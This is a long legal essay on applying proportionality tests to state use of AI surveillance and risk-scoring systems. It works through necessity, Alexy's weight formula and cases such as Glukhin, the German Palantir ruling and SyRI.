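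But the shorter list does little for most passers-by, because the cameras scan a million faces either way. Only the option of using extra officers avoids that, and they find 20 people, compared with 30 for the cameras with the short list. So a police force that cuts its list to serious suspects may find it harder to justify using the cameras at all, because they now find only ten more people than the officers would. A court would never make this comparison if it decided at Bilchitz's second step that finding 20 people out of 90 is not "substantial" and ruled out the officers. It seems better to rule out only alternatives that clearly don't work and keep doubtful ones until the end.

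The Indian Supreme Court's majority adopted Bilchitz's method in the Aadhaar case but did not really carry out its first step, because it left the petitioners to name the alternatives. The court was more thorough in *Association for Democratic Reforms v. Union of India* (2024), which concerned bonds that let donors give anonymously to political parties. The government said the bonds kept illegal cash out of politics. The judges named existing alternatives, including electronic payments for small donations and electoral trusts, which collect donations and pass them on to parties. These served the aim substantially and hid less from voters, so the bonds failed the necessity step.

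### Does this bring balancing in too early?

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, has criticised Canadian judges for weighing values at the necessity step. He thinks they risk deceiving themselves by making value judgments in a category that looks neutral, and that mixing the steps makes results more arbitrary and harder to predict. His criticism applies to the city too. Anyone who says that finding 30 people is good enough has already decided how much the other 60 matter, and elected politicians might reasonably want to make that decision themselves.

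Bilchitz accepts that his method involves some balancing but says it is limited. Judges compare the options with one another at the necessity step, then ask at the last step whether even the best one is worth having. Grimm's example is a law that lets the police shoot someone dead if nothing else would protect property. Like the lifetime driving ban for a parking offence, it fails only at the last step.

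Bilchitz has the stronger argument, at least for AI systems with adjustable settings. A strict necessity test only postpones the value judgment to the last step, where the comparison can mislead. Judges who weigh all 90 people found against the scanning of a million faces may approve the long list without noticing that its last 60 finds add little. But Grimm is right that the two kinds of judgment need separate labels. A court could first apply the strict test to remove wasteful options, then say openly what it is trading off when it compares the rest.

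### School gates, home exams and police drones

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. The gates would recognise pupils, and the system would also track people's movements, including those of visitors it could not identify. The council wanted to speed up entrance checks, reduce impersonation and detect unwanted movement.

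Marseille's administrative court annulled the facial recognition trial in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). It held that supervising pupils was a matter for head teachers and that pupils could not freely give consent to people with authority over them. It also found that the region had neither shown nor even argued that badges, with video surveillance if needed, would not achieve its aims well enough. Since an alternative only had to work well enough, the region could not have won just by pointing out that a pupil can lend someone a badge but not a face. The EU's judges accepted a similar argument when they upheld fingerprints on identity cards.

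The Marseille judges were applying the EU's data protection rule on biometric data, which has its own necessity requirement, and the region had given them no evidence to weigh. The ruling therefore makes clear who must justify such a system but gives little guidance on how much security a school has to give up.

In June 2020 a judge in Amsterdam allowed a more intrusive system in a harder situation. The pandemic had closed the universities, and the University of Amsterdam used the program Proctorio for some exams that students took at home. It recorded their screens, webcams, microphones and keystrokes and flagged unusual behaviour for a person to check. Two student councils and a student asked the court to ban it. Lodder and Westerdijk (2020) report in *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* that the university argued it wanted to spare students delays and would use the software only for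 exams that had no alternative. Amsterdam Law School (2020) told its students that before choosing monitoring it had considered other options, including several versions of each exam, limited time slots and preventing students from returning to earlier questions.

The chair of the central student council, quoted in NL Times' *Univ. Amsterdam students file lawsuit over test-taking software, privacy concerns* (2020), asked, "Who or what defines that there is really no other way?" When the students appealed, the burden of showing another way fell largely on them. They suggested an honour code, strict time limits, open questions with a plagiarism check, and live supervision by video call. The appeal judges ruled in June 2021 that the students had not shown a workable and sufficiently fraud-proof alternative for every kind of exam. That asks too much, because an alternative that suited half the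 exams would still have spared students half the recording. The students also gave no example of an exam in which the university had used the software although an alternative existed, which was a real gap in their case. They were seeking a provisional ban, so the ruling is weak authority on who bears the burden in a full trial.

The university had said that exams testing recall of facts could not become essays or oral exams. Eskens (2021), in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*, replied that recall should be central to a few first-year courses at most, so the argument could not cover the rest. In *De wettelijke mogelijkheden voor online proctoring door universiteiten zijn zeer beperkt* (Eskens, 2020), she had accepted that universities could hardly redesign large multiple-choice exams at the start of the pandemic, but pointed out that this excuse would weaken with time. It did for at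 least one other institution, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, which decided in 2021 to stop monitoring online exams from the 2022–23 academic year, except for some students abroad (AUAS, *Online Proctoring*). Approval granted because of an emergency should therefore lapse when the emergency ends.

In France, one dispute over police drones has been whether officials must consider alternatives before each use. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, barred the Paris police from using drones to watch gatherings and criticised the minister for not showing that the police needed them. Parliament then passed a law to authorise drones. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2021) objected that prefects, the local representatives of the national government, could still approve a flight without checking whether less intrusive tools would work.

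In January 2022 the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, upheld much of the law but added that check as a condition. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025) summarises it as a duty on the prefect to ensure that no less intrusive alternative exists. Vie-publique.fr's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* explains that prefects may also take account of serious physical danger to officers. A prefect could therefore send a drone over a violent crowd that officers could watch only at great risk. Convenience is not a listed reason, although a prefect who is short of officers may well argue that no other means is available.

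In December 2024 the Conseil d'État upheld the government's drone decree, which four associations had challenged. The rules forbid sound recording and facial recognition, and require the police to delete sensitive data within seven days. An official must apply the necessity step to each operation, and a judge can ask to see the reasons. This arrangement works only if prefects write down which alternatives they considered, because a judge can't test whether an operation was necessary from a form that merely repeats the legal wording.

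### What counts as an alternative to an AI system

The simplest alternative is to use no system at all. Unless a police force compares its cameras with that alternative, it can credit them with every arrest they lead to, including arrests that routine stops would have produced anyway.

The human process that the software replaces is another candidate, but it isn't always less intrusive. Officers who look for wanted people from memory don't scan anyone's face, but they might stop 200 people to find 20. Software with the city's low error rate would lead them to stop about 100 to find 90. Which is less intrusive depends on how much worse it is to be stopped than to be scanned. Human judgments also need evidence. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer who replaces an AI score with interviews still has to show that the interviews measure the right thing.

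A simple rule is often the most useful comparison for risk scoring. The welfare office in the earlier example used a score that flagged 11,000 claims, of which 1,200 were wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the office instead checked the 11,000 claims whose stated income differed most from tax records, and found 1,100 wrong ones. The score would pass the strict test because it found 100 more wrong claims. Under Bilchitz's method, the office would have to explain why finding those 100 claims justifies giving the software details of people's households and past addresses.

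The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (IPCO's TAP, 2025) recommends much the same comparison. It was written by a panel of technical experts that advises the office overseeing British public bodies' use of surveillance powers. The aid suggests asking why an AI model suits the task better than other automated methods, and in particular why fixed rules would not do. The panel says the aid is neither the legal test nor the office's policy.

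Other alternatives keep the same model but change the matching threshold, the length of the list, the hours and places of use, the input data, or how long the public body keeps the results. The panel's questions cover many of these, including whether less data would serve the purpose. The panel also raises the less obvious possibility that more intrusion during training or testing could reduce intrusion in use. For instance, if developers collected more photographs of groups that the software often confuses, fewer people from those groups might face false alerts on the street.

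The strict test is most likely to have some effect on a system's settings, because some of them can be changed without making the system less effective. The University of Amsterdam at first told students to film their whole room and later, by its own account, asked only for a view of the desk. If the desk view detected cheating equally well, the room scan was never necessary. Changing other settings does make a system less effective. The students wanted the software to record only now and then or to blur part of the picture, but the appeal judges rejected both because examiners would be less certain afterwards whether someone had cheated. Similarly, a higher alert threshold misses a few more wanted people, so the strict test lets the police keep the lower one, however many false alerts the change would prevent.

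There are far too many possible settings to test them all, and some alternatives are fanciful. Bilchitz therefore limits the list to what is practically feasible, but he warns that a government can abuse that limit by claiming to lack resources. In *S v Williams* (1995), a case about the whipping of young offenders, the state told South Africa's Constitutional Court that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The judges took that into account, but held that the state should make resources available, and discussed supervision and community service as alternatives. If a police force says it cannot afford extra officers, it should give the figures, including the cost of the cameras and the officers who work with them.

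### Who has to search, and what suppliers may hide

Some Israeli judges have held that anyone who challenges a law must name a specific alternative that achieves the aim and intrudes significantly less. This makes some practical sense, since a state cannot disprove every unmentioned alternative. But Bilchitz thinks this requirement lets judges avoid the work that the necessity step is meant to make them do. He would have both sides propose their leading alternatives and the court examine any claim that one of them is not feasible.

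People affected by an AI system can usually suggest an alternative but not test it. A passer-by can suggest a shorter watchlist, for example, but only the police can run the software with one. So it seems fair that the challenger should have to propose a plausible alternative, and that the state should then have to show, using test results, why it would be inadequate. The state should also have examined the obvious alternatives before choosing a system, including a simple rule and a few milder settings.

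The state may not have the results either. A supplier may know how its software performs at other thresholds, or without certain data, and keep this secret. A contract may forbid the customer to publish test results, charge for every change of settings, or allow only the supplier's engineers to make changes. The British panel suggests asking who may alter a model's parameters and when, and what assurances outside suppliers give about their data and processes. A public body that cannot answer these questions doesn't know whether a less intrusive version would have worked, and it should not pass the necessity step by relying on its supplier's secrecy.

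Outsiders are in an even weaker position. The Amsterdam students feared that Proctorio might track eye movements or recognise faces. The appeal judges required concrete signs that this was happening, which are hard to find without access to the software. In Marseille, the campaigners got the trial annulled but could not use the same claim to challenge the contracts with Cisco, the American technology company involved. French law requires a separate action, open only to people whose interests the contract harms directly enough.

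Public bodies have the most power over contract terms before they sign. They can insist on the right to test the software at other settings with their own data, to change those settings without the supplier's permission, and to disclose the results to a court. If a supplier refuses, the buyer has a reason to reconsider the alternatives.

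## How are the harms weighed against the benefits?

At the balancing step, judges compare a measure that has passed the first three steps with doing without it. They usually explain the comparison in words, often in a few sentences. Robert Alexy has tried to write down exactly what they compare.

### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy starts from a rule he calls the law of balancing. The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He then splits each side into three factors:

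weight of the right against the aim = (I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the aim)

- *I* is the intensity of the interference with the right. For the aim, it is the importance of serving that aim in this case, which depends on what would be lost if the state did nothing.
- *W* is the abstract weight, meaning how much the right or the aim matters apart from the case. Life, for instance, has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
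- *R* is the reliability of the evidence behind each claim.

The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. Intensity and abstract weight can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). These numbers double at each step because Alexy thinks a right resists interference more strongly as the interference becomes more serious. Reliability can be 1, 1/2 or 1/4, with 1/4 for a claim that is merely not obviously false. All the numbers stand for rough rankings, and Alexy doesn't suggest that judges can measure anything so exactly.

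Health warnings on cigarette packets illustrate the weighing. They interfere only lightly with tobacco companies' trade, and there is good evidence that they serve the serious aim of protecting health. If trade and health have equal abstract weights, dividing the harm by the benefit gives 1 ÷ 4, so the warnings are easily justified. A complete ban on tobacco would interfere seriously with that trade and raise the result to 4 ÷ 4.

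In the illustrative city, police scan a million passers-by for 100 wanted people. Suppose the judges give private life and public safety equal abstract weights, so that W cancels out, and rank finding the wanted people as a serious aim (4). Suppose also that the evidence about the intrusion is reliable (1). These rankings, like the city's other numbers, are invented.

| Intrusion | Evidence that the cameras serve the aim | Calculation | Result |
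|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2) | Half-reliable | 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) | 1, a tie |
| Moderate (2) | Reliable | 2 ÷ (4 × 1) | 0.5, the aim prevails |
| Serious (4) | Half-reliable | 4 ÷ (4 × 1/2) | 2, the right prevails |
| Serious (4) | Reliable | 4 ÷ (4 × 1) | 1, a tie |

Half-reliable evidence might come from a promising pilot in another city, and reliable evidence from a trial in which the force assigned vans to its own hotspots at random. With the same cameras and the same intrusion, the better evidence changes the result from a tie to one that favors the police. A force that skips the measurement at the suitability step therefore has a weaker case when the harms and benefits are weighed.

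Two of the four results are ties, which will be common on such coarse scales, so a court needs a rule for them. Alexy would leave a tie to the legislators, so the state wins. Where the state has to prove that a limit is justified, as in Canada, it seems more natural for the state to lose.

The importance of the aim is easy to overstate. Robbery is serious, but in the earlier comparison cameras with a short watchlist found only ten more people than extra officers would have. If the judges rank finding those ten as moderately important (2), a moderate intrusion results in a tie even if the evidence is reliable. Lord Reed's wording in *Bank Mellat* likewise counts the importance of the aim only to the extent that the measure contributes to it.

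The result also depends heavily on how the judges rank the intrusion. If they had ranked the scanning as a light intrusion (1), the police would have won even on the weaker evidence, since 1 ÷ 2 is 0.5. The formula doesn't determine that ranking, but judges who use it have to state which one they chose, so anyone who disagrees knows what to argue about.

### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

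In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court gave unusually detailed reasons for how serious it judged an intrusion to be. The case concerned software that links police databases and searches them together. Hesse bought such a program, Gotham, from the American company Palantir in 2017, ran it under the name hessenDATA, and passed a law to authorise it in 2018. Hamburg copied the law in 2019 but had not used it by the time of the ruling.

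By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these they were responding to a danger. In the other 12,000 they were acting earlier, to prevent serious offences they thought might follow. The judges reviewed only this earlier use. The software automatically included officers' daily work records, which contain the names of witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents.

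The right at stake was informational self-determination, a person's right to decide who may use their personal data and for what. The judges dealt with the first three steps in three paragraphs. They found that preventing serious crime more effectively was a legitimate aim, and that the software was suitable because it could reveal signs of planned crimes that officers would otherwise miss. They found it necessary because no milder method could produce the same intelligence "in an equally effective manner". A program that searches everything at once will almost always pass this strict version of the necessity test. On these steps the judges relied on the Hessian government's description of growing and more varied streams of data, and did not ask how many crimes the software had prevented.

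The laws failed at the balancing stage. In general, the judges said, an interference is more serious if it affects more people, if those people did nothing to prompt it, and if they have reason to fear worse consequences. Secrecy also makes it more serious because people can't go to court over a search they don't know about. For data analysis, the seriousness depends mostly on two things.

- *Kinds and amount of data.* The interference is more serious if the software can use data about witnesses and victims as well as suspects, data from other agencies or social networks, biometric data, or data that the police obtained by especially intrusive means such as bugging a home. It is less serious if officers have to add files by hand, if the law sets deletion dates, or if only a few qualified officers have access.
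- *Method of analysis.* Looking up a known person in several databases at once is fairly mild. Searching for statistical patterns without a suspect in mind is more serious, and so is software that rates how dangerous an individual is. Errors, discrimination and connections that nobody can retrace all add to the severity, and self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive.

The judges then said what the law must require at each level of severity. Their main threshold is an *identifiable danger*. The police must have specific facts that point to a type of incident, within a foreseeable time, involving particular people, though they need not know exactly how the harm will happen. General experience, such as the knowledge that burglars often strike again, is not enough.

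| Severity of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a weaker indication of danger to a particularly weighty interest |
| No more revealing than slow work by hand, or aimed only at places | A use that respects the purpose for which the police hold the data, and some ground for the search |

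The judges didn't use Alexy's formula, but the upper two levels fit it closely if an identifiable danger counts as reliable evidence (1) and a weaker indication as half-reliable (1/2). A serious interference (4) then needs a particularly weighty interest on reliable evidence (4 × 1). A less serious one (2) needs either an interest of considerable weight on reliable evidence (2 × 1) or a particularly weighty one on weaker evidence (4 × 1/2). Divided by the interference, each combination gives exactly 1, which is just enough for the state to succeed if ties go in its favour. The thresholds are easier to apply than the formula, because a police officer can check whether there are specific facts without weighing anything.

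The Hesse and Hamburg laws limited neither the data nor the methods, so the judges considered the possible interference very serious and applied the strictest threshold. The laws fell far short of that threshold because they required only a "justified" individual case and a link to a list of offences. The governments argued that their police did much less than the law allowed, and that no current software could do everything it allowed. The judges answered that they had to assess what the law permitted. Kenya's High Court took much the same approach to the power to collect DNA.

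Officers in Hesse were supposed to check that the data suited each search, but the interior ministry said that they routinely treated everything on the platform as suitable. It added that nobody who appeared in the case records was "uninvolved" as the police use the term.

The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse's police continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only if specific facts suggested a particularly serious offence and if similar offences endangering life or state security were likely to follow. Officers also had to justify each search in writing and leave out data from telephone surveillance and similarly intrusive methods.

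### New laws and new complaints

The ruling left legislators free to try again. Bäuerle (2026) points out in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that the court rejected the details of the laws, not the technique itself, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on police and intelligence data. A wave of new state and federal legislation followed.

Hesse's new version took effect on 12 July 2023. It allows analysis on three grounds: a concrete danger, an identifiable danger of offences of considerable significance, and the prevention of serious or particularly serious offences. It also lists the datasets the police may use, and bans data from bugged homes and remote searches of computers. In June 2024 six people challenged it in *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024), a complaint written by their lawyer.

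The dispute is about which row of the table applies. Hesse's second and third grounds resemble the two options for less serious interferences, so they can be lawful only if the new limits make the analysis less serious. Singelnstein argues that the limits don't do this, because the law sets no limit on the amount of data, does not exclude AI, and leaves many details to administrative rules. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, made a similar criticism in its March 2026 submission to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which objects that the law leaves the methods open.

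Baden-Württemberg (2025) published a draft with nearly the same three grounds, so the answer will matter well beyond Hesse. Graded thresholds have a weakness, because a legislature that wants the lower threshold can write limits that look substantial, and judges may take years to decide whether they are.

The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases, supports the complaints. Its challenges to the new Hessian law and to a Bavarian law are pending, according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. Bavaria's police had used their Palantir platform for at least a year without a legal basis. North Rhine-Westphalia amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint against the state's police law. The amended law still permits the use of Gotham. *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026),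 an interview with the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz, reports that police in four German states were using Palantir's software in December 2026.

Two opposition parties in Berlin have also asked the city's constitutional court to review its police law, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a list of reports on the news site netzpolitik.org. The list includes a new police law in Saxony. The federal government proposed similar powers for the federal police forces in April 2026, according to a Bundestag paper.

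Critics disagree about where the main problem lies. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, think the 2023 judgment gave legislators good controls, especially over which data the software may use, and cannot see why legislators have used them so little. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to an earlier step, in which the police prepare for analysis by copying records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one permanent pool. He regards this as a serious interference even if nobody ever searches the pool. The European Court of Human Rights likewise held in *S. and Marper* that storing DNA profiles is itself an interference. Botta considers the laws already unconstitutional because they set no storage limits for the pool and no threshold for adding records to it.

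### A protester on the Moscow metro

The German judges weighed a law in the abstract against aims as serious as preventing murder, while in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights weighed a single use of facial recognition against a very minor aim.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester whom the authorities were prosecuting. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then under 300 euros, for demonstrating alone with a "quickly (de)assembled object" without notifying the authorities.

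Glukhin said officers told him facial recognition cameras had identified him. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record such searches or tell anyone about them. The judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had found him so quickly, and the government did not expressly deny it. Without that inference, the lack of records would have protected the police from review.

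The judges strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough to satisfy the legality requirement, but they decided the case on whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. They called the technology highly intrusive, particularly when police use it live, and asked for the highest level of justification. Glukhin's offence was minor, and he had endangered nobody. The judges concluded that using facial recognition against someone in his position was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

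On Alexy's scale, this is a serious intrusion (4) against a light aim (1), so the right clearly outweighs the aim whatever the evidence. The software had apparently found the right man, so greater accuracy would not have helped the state's case and would only have made peaceful protesters easier to find. The judgment doesn't settle whether police may use live facial recognition to find violent suspects, which is a much more important aim.

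### Number plates in Lucerne

In October 2024, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court reviewed changes to the police law of the canton of Lucerne. One provision let cameras read the number plates of all passing vehicles, compare them with search lists and keep the data for up to 100 days. The court struck it down, partly because it mainly served criminal investigation, which is a matter for federal law. The court also found it disproportionate, because it would have let the police reconstruct the journeys of a great many drivers they did not suspect of anything. It also struck down a provision that linked Lucerne's police data with other forces' systems.

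The judges kept a third provision, on software that looks for links between serial crimes such as burglaries, but read it narrowly to exclude facial recognition and self-learning systems. Swiss judges strike down a cantonal law only if they can find no reading compatible with the constitution. The German judges took the opposite approach in 2023, requiring legislators to write such limits into the law itself. The Swiss method preserves a useful power even when the law is badly drafted, but the German one seems better for people outside the police, who could not learn from the Lucerne law alone what the software may not do.

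In its *Beschwerde* (2026), the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft brings the question back to the same court, asking it to strike down data-processing provisions that Zurich's parliament adopted in March 2026.

### Do tiny harms to many people add up?

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal declined to add up the negligible effects on everyone the Cardiff cameras had scanned. It reasoned that an impact with very little weight does not become weightier because other people experienced it too, and that balancing requires judgment and is "not a question of simple multiplication".

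There is a good argument against adding up small burdens across many people. Rights protect individuals, and such sums can produce monstrous results. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station during a World Cup match, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him however many millions are watching, which means that the viewers' small disappointments don't add up to something that outweighs his pain. In law, adding up burdens would also rule out too much. If a court gave each scan in the city a weight of 1 and added up a million of them, no aim on Alexy's scale could justify the cameras, or even an ordinary security camera in a busy station.

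Police forces add up the benefits of their cameras. London's police report their arrests as a yearly total, and nobody asks them to justify the cameras by the benefit to a single Londoner. A court that weighs total benefits against the harm to one person at a time is making an unfair comparison.

One fair way to compare the harms and benefits is to look at both from the position of a single passer-by. Suppose that the city's cameras prevent 50 robberies among the million people scanned and cause ten false alerts. Each passer-by gets a 1 in 20,000 chance of being spared a robbery, in exchange for a brief scan and a 1 in 100,000 chance that officers will stop them by mistake. Many people would reasonably accept that. This comparison avoids multiplication and still favours the police, but only if someone has shown that the cameras prevent 50 robberies. If they prevent only one, a passer-by is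 ten times as likely to be wrongly stopped as to be spared a robbery.

This comparison leaves out losses that people share. The freedom to cross a city without identity checks by the authorities is valuable partly because everyone has it, and scanning one person barely reduces it. In 2018 the German Constitutional Court held that police number-plate checks interfered with the rights of every driver checked, including those whose plates matched nothing. It reasoned in part that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state recording them arbitrarily.

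The 2023 judgment on data analysis treats the number of people affected as one measure of severity. It treats a check as less serious if it takes seconds and leads to no further action when nothing matches. In the city's case, a single scan would then be light (1), but the scale of the operation might raise it to moderate (2). With half-reliable evidence, the result would move from 0.5 to 1, making the scans harder for the police to justify. That seems the right role for the number of people affected. The Court of Appeal was correct that weighing isn't multiplication, but that doesn't mean scanning a million people should weigh the same as scanning one.

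Scanlon's example also gives no reason to ignore repeated harms to the same person. Someone who walks past fixed cameras on the way to and from work 220 days a year is scanned 440 times, whereas Bridges complained of two scans. A court that reviews one deployment at a time can find the harm from each one negligible without ever considering the year as a whole. Judges would do better to weigh the whole policy, over a realistic period, for the person it affects most often.

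German lawyers extend this idea to different forms of surveillance. In a 2010 ruling on stored telephone data, the Constitutional Court said that legislators who add a new form of mass data storage must take account of those that already exist. The hackers' association ends its statement on Hesse with an overall account of surveillance, known in German as an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and a judge reviewing one law can hardly assess every other surveillance power in the country. But a government proposing a new system could at least list the existing systems that cover the same people.

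### People who stay away

Counting scans and wrongful stops leaves out some harms, including the chilling effect, which occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that the state is watching. The judges in *Glukhin* took into account that facial recognition could deter people from demonstrating, as Silkie Carlo said it had deterred her in London. When people stay home, others lose out too, because a smaller demonstration is weaker.

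The evidence for these effects is limited. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence collected. Street cameras might have a weaker or stronger effect on what people do than online surveillance has on what they read. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events where police used live facial recognition. But people don't always do what they tell a survey, and some of them may have got used to the cameras since.

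A court should ask for the same quality of evidence that the cameras deter protesters as that the sight of a police van deters thieves, since both effects are equally invisible. A sceptical judge can fairly question the proof that protesters are deterred, because anyone can claim to feel deterred, those who stayed home are not in court, and the effect would soon fade if police never used the cameras against protesters. But if the court accepts the police's claim about thieves on plausibility alone, it should accept the claim about protesters too.

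Where a measure interferes with several rights, Alexy's formula adds their products together in the numerator, provided that they don't count the same harm twice. On the city's shopping street, the cameras interfere only with private life, and with reliable evidence the result is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Now suppose the police move the van to a political march to look for the same wanted people. The judges might rank the possible effect on freedom of assembly as serious but the evidence for it as half-reliable, which adds 4 × 1/2. The result becomes (2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1, a tie. The same cameras can therefore be justified on a shopping street and doubtful at a march, which is a good reason to approve places and occasions separately.

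### Errors that fall on one group

Averages can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose that 100,000 of the city's million passers-by belong to an ethnic minority, and that eight of the ten false alerts fall on them. The average false-alert rate is still 1 in 100,000 per scan, but the minority's rate is 1 in 12,500 and everyone else's is 1 in 450,000. A commuter from the minority who passes the cameras 440 times a year has about a 3.5 per cent chance of a false alert that year, against about 0.1 per cent for a colleague outside the minority who makes the same journey.

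The numbers are invented, but the false alerts in the London police's 2025 report were just as uneven. The consequences may also differ between groups. A five-minute stop is probably worse for someone the police have stopped many times than for someone they have never stopped before.

Courts can leave discrimination to equality law, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*. A police force then can't excuse discrimination by pointing to a large number of arrests, but the balancing goes ahead as if everyone faced the average risk. The German judges instead counted discrimination as part of the severity of the interference. They noted that automation can also reduce discrimination, but said the risk becomes less tolerable the closer the effects come to the kinds of unequal treatment the constitution forbids.

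Courts can use both methods. They can apply equality law as a separate limit, and also weigh the harms against the benefits for the worst-affected group before asking whether the cameras are justified for the whole population. A force that has measured its false-alert rate for each group already has most of the figures this requires. If the balance is acceptable on average but not for the worst-affected group, the police could raise the matching threshold or shorten the watchlist before giving up the cameras.

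Legislators have been slow to write such checks into law. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises the German federal bills on data analysis for leaving open how the police should prevent discrimination, and for doing too little to stop officers from searching all the available data for one small piece of information.

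## Can an affected person challenge the answer?

Careful limits in a police law or camera policy do little for the people affected unless one of them can take the state to court. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision or deployment, challenge them and obtain a remedy. A challenger needs five things, and the proportionality test provides only some of them.

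| What a challenger needs | What the proportionality test supplies | What depends on other law |
|---|---|---|
| To know that the state used the system | Very little, since the test starts once there is a case | Duties to notify people, public registers, freedom of information |
| Standing, the right to bring the case | A broad idea of interference, which covers people whose data the state only scanned or stored | Rules on who may sue, and whether associations may |
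| Evidence of how the system works | The burden on the state, which loses if it can't justify the measure | Rights of access to data and documents, duties to give reasons |
| A court able to assess the evidence | An order for the questions | Court experts, confidential inspection, regulators |
| A remedy | A finding that the measure is unjustified | Powers to annul, to exclude evidence and to award compensation |

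The test helps an affected person most with evidence. If the state must justify an interference, it can't win by keeping judges from learning how its system works. A Dutch court ruled this way in 2020.

### SyRI and its secret risk model

The Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, allowance or tax fraud. It grew out of earlier data matching, such as a 2005 check that used water companies' consumption figures to verify the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave the system its own legal basis from January 2014, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

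Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, could ask the minister for social affairs to run a project. They could supply data in seventeen categories, among them work, fines, taxes, housing, pensions, debts and health insurance. A foundation linked the records, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model, a set of indicators that together suggested a higher risk of fraud. It then decoded the records of the people the model flagged and passed them to government analysts, who decided who merited a risk report. The report only marked someone as worth investigating, but the minister could keep it for up to two years and give it to police or prosecutors on request.

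The government announced each project in its official gazette, and city councils could write to residents beforehand using a model letter. Officials did not tell individuals that they were the subject of a risk report. People could find out only by asking, and few would think to ask if they had never heard of the register.

Four civil society groups, a national council of benefit clients and two writers sued, and the country's largest trade union confederation joined them. The state argued that one of the groups and both writers had no right to bring the claim. The judges accepted that the groups represented people whose rights were at stake, so the case did not depend on whether SyRI had ever processed either writer's data.

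The judges agreed with the state that social security depends on public trust, that fraud damages that trust, and that the government should use new technology to fight fraud. They therefore found the aim legitimate. They left open whether the legislation was clear enough to satisfy the legality requirement. But they held that a state introducing a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, an idea the European Court of Human Rights had applied to Britain's DNA database. The law therefore had to let people weigh the interests "in a transparent and verifiable manner".

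The government would not disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, because people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. The claimants described SyRI as deep learning and an untargeted trawl through data, while the state described it as a simple comparison of existing records. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had withheld the evidence needed to settle the question.

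The secrecy then counted against the state at the balancing step. The legislation did not specify which facts could justifiably mark someone as a higher risk, so a person with a risk report could not contest it. Nor could the judges check the model for discrimination, which mattered because the government had used SyRI only in poor or troubled neighbourhoods, where it might unintentionally link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. The law also allowed so many kinds of data that the judges could hardly think of any it excluded, and it did not require independent review of projects in advance. The judges concluded that the safeguards were too weak for so serious an interference, that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, and that its central provisions had no binding effect.

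The claimants would have lost if they had needed to prove that SyRI was inaccurate or biased, because the state held all the evidence. The court did not establish that the system discriminated, and it did not ask how much fraud the system had found. A state that published its model and appointed an independent reviewer might therefore pass the same test with a system that finds very little fraud. Duroy and Scheinin criticize judges in surveillance cases for checking safeguards instead of asking for results, and that criticism applies here too.

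The government had some reason to worry that disclosure would help people evade detection. Someone who knew that low water consumption suggested an empty flat could leave a tap running. That is a reason to keep a few indicators from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole model from judges. The court didn't require complete publication, and it refused the claimants' request for an order to disclose the models used in two projects.

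### What replaced SyRI

The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system under that name. In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the ministry had kept using a slimmed-down version of the same approach in some of the country's poorest neighbourhoods. The ruling had removed one piece of legislation, so anyone who objected to data matching carried out on another legal basis would have had to discover it and bring a new challenge.

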